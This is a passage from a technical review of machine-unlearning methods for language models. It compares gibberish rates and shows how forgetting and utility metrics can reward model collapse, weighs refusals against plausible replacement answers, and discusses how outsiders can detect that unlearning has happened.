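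IdkPO and the IDK method in the DareU study also gave different results, although both train Llama-2 to answer "I don't know" with a DPO loss on the same 400 questions. Lu and colleagues found no gibberish with IDK after one training pass. In the earlier IdkPO study, which used ten passes, the judge rejected 35% of the answers, including "hh alloof. hopefully." The extra passes are a plausible cause, since the DPO loss can keep falling after the model has learned to refuse.

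### Rankings that recur

The most consistent result is that NPO produces less gibberish than gradient-based methods when both have a retain term or both lack one. In SUITE, NPO had a lower rate than gradient difference in five of the six combinations of model and setting, and tied in the sixth. Its Text Cleanness was higher in all four settings that Mekala and colleagues tested. Without a retain term, NPO's rate in the DareU study was 23.58%, compared with 100% for gradient ascent.

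Gradient difference scores higher than NPO on Forget Utility only in the 5% task, by 0.51 to 0.35. But the judge also rejects contradictions, which NPO often produces, so this exception may have little to do with gibberish.

NPO always produced some gibberish in SUITE and the DareU study, at rates from 8.5% to 30.2%. That range is much narrower than for gradient difference or PDU. However, these rates come from tuned models, and the learning-rate sweep shows that NPO can quickly get worse when the learning rate changes.

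Gibberish rates vary among refusal-based methods, so knowing that a method aims at a refusal is not enough to predict whether its output will be readable. JensUn++ and IDK were at or near 0%, JensUn had one of the highest rates, and IdkPO ranged from no gibberish on TOFU's smallest task to at least 8% on Llama-3.2, if the classifier is right.

The order of the worst methods in SUITE also changes with the setting. In the sequential setting, gradient difference had the highest rate on Llama and Ministral, while JensUn and PDU practically tied on Qwen. In the joint setting, JensUn had the highest rate on all three models. PDU produced less gibberish than NPO in one case, on Ministral in the joint setting, where their rates were 8.7% and 11.0%.

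DareU, AltPO and JensUn++ all did well, but each method's developers ran its tests and tuned the baselines themselves. No study compares the three directly. JensUn++ has the strongest record so far, because its gibberish rate stayed at or below 0.1% on three models in both settings. DareU's 4.08% comes from one model and an unnamed detector. AltPO's scores come from two models and don't give an exact rate. A fair comparison would require training all three on the same data, tuning them with the same effort and judging their answers with the same detector.

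## Reading the rate beside forgetting and utility scores

An unlearning method can get a gibberish rate of 0% by changing almost nothing. In the DareU study, fine-tuning on the retain set produced no gibberish because the model had hardly forgotten anything. Papers therefore also report how much a model has forgotten and how well it handles other material. Many of these scores are designed for models that still write sentences, so a collapsed model can score well on them.

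### Forgetting scores that improve with collapse

ROUGE-L recall can't distinguish gibberish from refusals, since both score about zero on the forget questions. The truth ratio, another TOFU measure, has a less obvious weakness. TOFU supplies a paraphrase of each correct answer and several similar but incorrect answers. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, define the ratio as

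$$R = \frac{\text{average } P(\text{incorrect answer})}{P(\text{paraphrased correct answer})},$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, adjusted for length. A model that knows the fact prefers the correct answer, so its ratio is low. A model that doesn't know it should find all the answers about equally likely, which gives a ratio near 1.

Lu and colleagues reported both scores in the table for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 10% task. They treat a higher truth ratio as better.

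| Model | Gibberish rate | ROUGE-L recall, forget questions | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0.908 | 0.508 |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.381 | 0.669 |
| Gradient ascent | 100% | 0.000 | 0.739 |
| SCRUB | 45.25% | 0.268 | 0.738 |
| NPO | 23.58% | 0.286 | 0.596 |
| SCRN | 10.75% | 0.292 | 0.774 |
| DareU | 4.08% | 0.407 | 0.564 |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 0.419 | 0.541 |
| IDK | 0% | 0.028 | 0.530 |

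The four methods that produced the most gibberish have the four highest truth ratios, and three of them score above the retrained model. Gradient ascent, which produced only gibberish, looks better at forgetting than a model that never saw the data.

This can happen because the ratio depends only on the relative sizes of the probabilities. If a healthy model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3 and the incorrect ones 0.2, the ratio is 0.67. The ratio is still 0.67 if a collapsed model gives them 0.0003 and 0.0002, although that model would almost never write any of these answers.

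A collapsed model doesn't always have a higher truth ratio than a retrained one. On Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent had a truth ratio of 0.512, below the retrained model's 0.537. But that was higher than for every other unlearning method in the comparison, even though gradient ascent's ROUGE-L recall was only 0.003 on both the forget and retain questions.

TOFU's forget quality test has the same problem because it compares the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. On the 1% task, gradient difference got a p-value of 0.10, which counts as successful forgetting, but the judge that Mekala and colleagues used accepted only 5% of its answers. On the 10% task, NPO passed with a p-value of 0.68, but the judge accepted 20% of its answers.

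The "always always always" answer in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* is an extreme case, with scores of 0.00 for probability, ROUGE-L and truth ratio. Zero is the best possible score here because the paper inverts the truth ratio to $\max(0, 1-R)$. Truth ratio results from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same version. The inverted version gives zero to any model with a ratio of 1 or more, so it cannot distinguish a model with no preference from one that strongly prefers incorrect answers.

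The same paper gives an example of a correct NPO answer that received low scores. Asked which language an invented author usually writes in, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English," which shares few words with the longer reference answer. The probability score fell from 0.98 before unlearning to 0.06, and ROUGE-L fell from 1.00 to 0.20. A reader who saw only the scores might think that both models had forgotten. The paper therefore adds a language model judge that separately rates how natural an answer is and how far its content differs from the original answer.

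Measuring the distance from the retrained model helps, because it penalizes scores that are too low as well as too high. Lu and colleagues report a Tug-of-War score that combines the gaps in ROUGE-L on three sets of questions: forget, retain and test. Multiplying together one minus each gap comes close to their published value for gradient ascent:

$$(1-0.381)(1-0.916)(1-0.818) = 0.009.$$

The score is low mainly because the model also failed on the retain and test questions. A model that matched the retrained one perfectly on those two sets but wrote only gibberish on the forget questions would score $1-0.381 = 0.619$, slightly above the 0.614 of gradient difference, which produced no gibberish.

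### The best score in the CLReg sweep

Tang and Khanna show how this can affect the choice of settings. Their Unlearning Score is the harmonic mean of a forget score and TOFU's Model Utility. The forget score is itself a harmonic mean over several measures, each converted to the progress made from the original model towards the retrained one:

$$\text{progress} = \min\left(1,\; \frac{|m_{\text{unlearned}} - m_{\text{original}}|}{|m_{\text{retrained}} - m_{\text{original}}|}\right).$$

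For gradient ascent, the ROUGE-L figures in the DareU table give a fraction of $0.908/0.527 = 1.72$, which the formula caps at 1. A model that matched the retrained one exactly would also get 1, so the formula doesn't penalize unlearning that goes too far.

The table shows the results as the weight of the CLReg term increases. Recovery measures how far the forgotten answers returned when an attacker retrained the model on 40 of the 400 forget examples, so lower is better.

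| Weight of the CLReg term | Unlearning Score | Recovery | Mean clean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.688 | 0.310 | 0.868 |
| 0.3 | 0.766 | 0.212 | 0.887 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.220 | 0.781 |
| 1 | 0.785 | 0.241 | 0.585 |
| 2 | 0.780 | 0.251 | 0.481 |

A developer who looked only at the Unlearning Score would choose a weight of 1. That weight raises the score by 0.019 compared with a weight of 0.3, but it lowers the mean clean probability by 0.302. Tang and Khanna acknowledge that degenerate text raises the forget score because it, too, avoids reproducing the forgotten answer.

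They argue that the gains at a weight of 1 are still real, because incoherent output would not make the model harder to retrain. That seems fair, but resistance to retraining was even better at 0.3. Their stronger reason for preferring 1 is a separate test with four successive removal requests on news articles. With a weight of 0.3, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.473 after the first request to 0.103 after the third, while with a weight of 1 it stayed above 0.4. A weight of 0.3 may therefore be a poor choice for a developer who expects many removal requests, even though it worked better for a single one.

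### Utility scores that miss local collapse

Scores for general ability can stay high when a model breaks down only on the forgotten subject, because they don't include questions about it. The table compares results from Peleg and colleagues for Llama-3.2-3B. The first four rows come from the main sequential test, and the last two come from tuning runs on the Challenger topic at high learning rates. Those runs have no gibberish rate.

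| Model | Gibberish rate, forget questions | MMLU | Entropy, everyday requests | Relative Generation Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4% | 58.0 | 752 | – |
| Gradient difference | 84.1% | 57.2 | 722 | 47.4% |
| JensUn++ | 0.0% | 57.8 | 728 | 48.5% |
| NPO | 25.3% | 58.2 | 600 | 37.5% |
| NPO, learning rate 0.00002 | – | 54.0 | 209 | 9.4% |
| RMU, learning rate 0.0003 | – | 23.5 | 566 | 3.6% |

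Gradient difference and JensUn++ score almost the same on the three general measures, although gradient difference produced gibberish on most forget questions and JensUn++ produced none. The MMLU drop from 58.0 to 57.2 is also smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.1 points for a 2,000-question test.

The last two rows show that a single utility score can miss even widespread damage. At the higher learning rate, NPO's writing collapsed, but MMLU fell by only four points. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model can pick the right option even if it can't write a good paragraph. The RMU model, by contrast, scored about the same as random guessing on MMLU and almost never won a quality comparison, yet its entropy was higher than that of some usable models. Its output was probably varied nonsense, which entropy does not detect.

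Even a wider set of general tests can fail to detect repetitive output. Tang and Khanna ran 13 tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other abilities on the CLReg model with a weight of 1. Eight scores rose and none fell by more than 0.037, even though the model's answers to forget questions were highly repetitive.

Questions close to the forgotten subject are more sensitive to damage. Peleg and colleagues asked about facts that involve the forgotten entities but not the forgotten events, such as the year of the Challenger shuttle's first flight. The original model scored 44.0 on these questions, compared with 38.7 after unlearning with JensUn++ and 17.3 after unlearning with gradient difference. The lower scores suggest damage near the forget set, but they don't distinguish gibberish from refusals and ordinary mistakes.

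ROUGE-L recall can also miss gibberish in answers about retained knowledge. Yuan and colleagues describe a model that correctly answered that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and then wrote "work work work". The answer still had a perfect recall of 1 because recall doesn't penalize extra text. They added a token entropy measure to catch such endings, but apply it only to the retain set. Their combined forgetting score still improves when a model collapses on the forget questions.

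### Telling five outcomes apart

Separate gibberish rates for forget prompts and other prompts, together with a reading of the answers themselves, are enough to identify the main outcomes:

| Outcome | Gibberish, forget prompts | Gibberish, other prompts | ROUGE-L recall, forget questions | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local collapse | High | Low | Near 0 | Neighbouring prompts, to find how far the damage spreads |
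| Global collapse | High | High | Near 0 | Open-ended requests, since MMLU may hardly change |
| Refusal | Low | Low | Near 0 | The share of refusals on retain and unrelated prompts |
| Fluent replacement | Low | Low | Near the retrained model's | Whether the answers fit the question and are harmful |
| Failure to forget | Low | Low | Usually high, but low for a short paraphrase | Whether the answers contain the forgotten facts |

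The last two outcomes are the easiest to confuse. The correct answer "She mainly writes in English" had a lower ROUGE-L score than the retrained model's average on the forget questions, so only fact-checking the answer can show that the model has retained the information.

A model can also both collapse and fail to forget, sometimes in the same answer. The gradient difference model did this when it gave Steve Jobs's correct one-dollar salary and then listed ever smaller amounts. Evaluators should label each answer for whether it is readable and whether it reveals facts the model was meant to forget, then count the combinations. Two separate averages would not show how often readable answers reveal those facts.

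### Plausible answers or refusals

The table doesn't show which outcome a developer should want. Mekala et al. and Lu et al. want the unlearned model to answer as a retrained model would, with a plausible reply that fits the question.

Yuan and colleagues object that plausible replies are often false. They had GPT-4o check a retrained TOFU model's answers to the forget questions, and it judged 74% to be hallucinations. In one example, the model said a fictional author's father was a "renowned makeup artist" when he was a civil engineer. To stop such errors from spreading, a real person might have to publish the facts they had asked to have removed.

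One reply is that a retrained model would invent the same kind of answer, so unlearning does no additional harm. This is a good defence of the method, but the false answers can still harm the people they describe. More practically, Mekala and colleagues train on several alternative answers per question so that the model is not confident in any one of them, and suggest that a developer could then filter out uncertain answers. But the system would have to replace those answers with something, most obviously a refusal.

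The retrained model is also hard to use as a standard outside a benchmark like TOFU, because finding and deleting every relevant document from a huge training set is rarely possible. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a retrained model cannot serve as a direct reference for language models. It proposes a simpler goal, which is that the model should no longer memorize the chosen content and should preserve everything else. A model that answered every forget question with a row of commas would meet that goal, so the goal must also require readable answers.

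Peleg and colleagues want clear refusals because methods that only suppress an answer don't control what the model says instead. They asked models about a widely reported 2007 incident in Britney Spears's life. The correct answer is that she shaved her head, but after unlearning, the gradient difference and NPO models replied with sexual or criminal allegations. Peleg and colleagues call such output ethically and legally unacceptable. A gibberish rate would not reveal this problem, because a short false allegation is readable.

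The argument is strongest for real people and sensitive subjects, and weaker for harmless facts, where an invented answer may do little damage. The example also doesn't show how often the models invent harmful answers, which would need a separate count.

Lu and colleagues object that refusals reveal whose data the developer has removed. Whether they do depends on how the model answers questions about people it has never heard of. TOFU models answer almost every question because their fine-tuning data contains no refusals, so a refusal stands out. Ordinary chat models already decline some questions about things they don't know, and Peleg and colleagues based their refusals on those replies. An outsider who got the same reply about a removed person and an invented one could not tell which had been removed.

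JensUn++ doesn't fully achieve this, because Peleg and colleagues added "Unfortunately," to the start of the refusal to make forgetting more durable. If the unlearned model uses that word only when refusing questions about forgotten subjects, it could identify them. An evaluator could check by asking about matched sets of forgotten, unknown and invented people and comparing how often the model refuses and what wording it uses.

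A refusal may also hide knowledge that the model still has. In *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained to say "I don't know" by drawing 100 answers to each question. Even the most revealing of the 100 usually leaked little, but when the model was made to continue from "The answer is:", most questions produced substantial leaks. JensUn++ trains against this by teaching the model to switch to a refusal after part of the original answer.

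For a chat model that already declines questions about unknown people, a refusal in its usual words seems the best choice. It avoids invented claims and doesn't have to reveal which subject was removed. If a model normally answers everything, developers have to choose between a refusal that stands out and a false answer that sounds confident.

### Deliberate collapse

Scholten and colleagues deliberately cause model collapse, by which they mean that a model's possible answers to a question narrow until they hardly vary. This differs from generation collapse, because a model that always gives the same well-written refusal has collapsed in their sense but produces no gibberish.

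Their method, Partial Model Collapse (PMC), works in repeated steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each forget question.
2. A reward scores each answer by how little it resembles the answer the model gave before unlearning.
3. The model trains on the highest-scoring answer, along with ordinary retain examples.

The reward for an answer $x$ is

$$r(x) = 1 - \text{ROUGE-L}(x, y),$$

where $y$ is the original answer. The method never trains directly on the true answer to a forget question, which Scholten and colleagues consider better for privacy. They prove that under ideal conditions the reward rises to its maximum, but many kinds of text can reach that maximum. In practice, the models ended up with hallucinations, gibberish or refusals such as "There is no public information".

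Llama-3.2-3B usually gave a blank answer to forget questions and their paraphrases. A blank shares no words with the original answer, so it earns the full reward of 1 and a perfect score on the paper's measure of unlearning, both of which use ROUGE-L. PMC's lead over other methods on that measure is therefore good evidence that it removes information from the output, but not that users get a useful reply.

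Scholten and colleagues defend this narrower aim of removing information from the output. They leave rewards that encourage refusals or penalize gibberish and hallucinations to future work. This is a reasonable way to test the mechanism, but before deployment a developer would need to change the reward and report separate rates for blank outputs, unreadable outputs and refusals.

Yuan and colleagues go further towards meaningless output in their own method, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about each next token of an answer in the forget set. If this succeeded completely, every token in the vocabulary would be equally likely, and sampled text would be a string of random tokens. They prefer this target because it is well defined and does not encourage plausible falsehoods. A high gibberish rate would then partly mean that the method had worked as intended, so readers need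 to know a method's intended output before treating the rate as a count of failures.

### Gibberish as a sign of unlearning

Mekala and colleagues argue that nonsense output can expose the removal. An outsider could learn that someone altered the model, which subject they removed, or what the removed facts were. Global collapse mostly reveals that the model was altered, since every subject looks equally broken, while local collapse also reveals which subject was removed.

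Even a low gibberish rate can reveal unlearning to an attacker who asks enough questions. The reported rate for DareU is 4.08%, and TOFU has 20 questions per author. If the gibberish were spread evenly and independently, about 57% of the forgotten authors would have at least one gibberish answer. The original and retrained models in the same study produced none, so one such answer would be a strong clue that a model had undergone unlearning.

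Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested whether an attacker who can only question the deployed model can spot forgotten data from its responses. They scored how abnormal each response looks and compared responses about the forgotten data with responses to generic or synthetic data. The result is an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen response from one group scores higher than one from the other. A value of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

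Tiwary and colleagues classify 11 methods on TOFU's 10% task as robust, partly robust or leaking. Gradient difference, RMU and DPO were among the four that leaked. NPO, PDU and UNDIAL were among the four robust methods, and gradient ascent was partly robust.

These results only partly support the claim. Gradient difference often produces gibberish, and its output was easy to detect. But DPO, which usually trains models towards refusals, also leaked, which suggests that readable text can be just as conspicuous. This fits Lu and colleagues' worry about refusals. The abnormality scores combine several features of the responses, so the summary doesn't show how much gibberish contributed to detection.

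A robust result doesn't prove that the output is good, either. If a method damages all responses equally, the attacker has no undamaged responses to compare with the forgotten ones. This may partly explain gradient ascent's middling result. Whether a method counts as robust may also depend on the model. PDU counts as robust in the summary, but in tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its leakage score more than doubled after Tiwary and colleagues applied their own fix. It must therefore have had a lot of room for improvement.

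Attackers who can see token probabilities can identify forgotten answers without relying on gibberish. Scholten and colleagues turned 84 TOFU forget questions into multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers reworded, and picked the option that the unlearned model considered least likely. After NPO, when that option's probability was very small, it was often the correct answer, because unlearning had made the correct answer so unlikely. PMC did not show this pattern.

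Lu and colleagues' results on paper abstracts contain a similar case. They ran a membership inference attack, which uses each text's least likely tokens to distinguish training texts from unseen ones. The attack's AUROC was 0.580 on the retrained Llama model, close to guessing, and 0.026 on the SCRUB model. The SCRUB model's forgotten abstracts had become far less likely than abstracts it had never seen, so an attacker who reversed the rule would get 0.974, even though 0.026 looks like excellent privacy.

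*ForgetMark* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. The developer makes a model forget a small set of chosen answers, and the unusually low probabilities of those answers later serve as a fingerprint to prove who owns the model. The prompts are natural text and the method doesn't depend on a fixed response, so unlearning can leave measurable traces without any visible breakdown.

Some people may want such traces to exist. Tiwary and colleagues argue that someone who requests deletion deserves evidence that it happened. A provider can supply that evidence without producing strange output, because it holds both the original and the unlearned model. For each answer, it can calculate the average gap

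$$G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log p_{\text{original}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{unlearned}}(y_t)\big],$$

where each probability depends on the question and the preceding tokens. If the gap is large for the forgotten data and small for the retained data, the provider can show that the model changed in the right place.

For methods without a clear gap, Tiwary and colleagues train the model towards an average gap of at least 6 on forget answers. This makes each token of the old answer about 400 times less likely on average, a much larger change than imitating a retrained model would usually require. To keep users from noticing, their system then drafts replies with the original model and rejects any draft with a gap above a threshold. It blocks the rejected draft's content words and tries again.

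This improved the average leakage score by 0.11 on TOFU's 1% task and by about 0.25 on the two larger tasks. However, the provider has to keep running the original model, which still contains the data. The person who asked for deletion would see replies from a filtered version of the original model, even though the evidence they get would be about the unlearned one.
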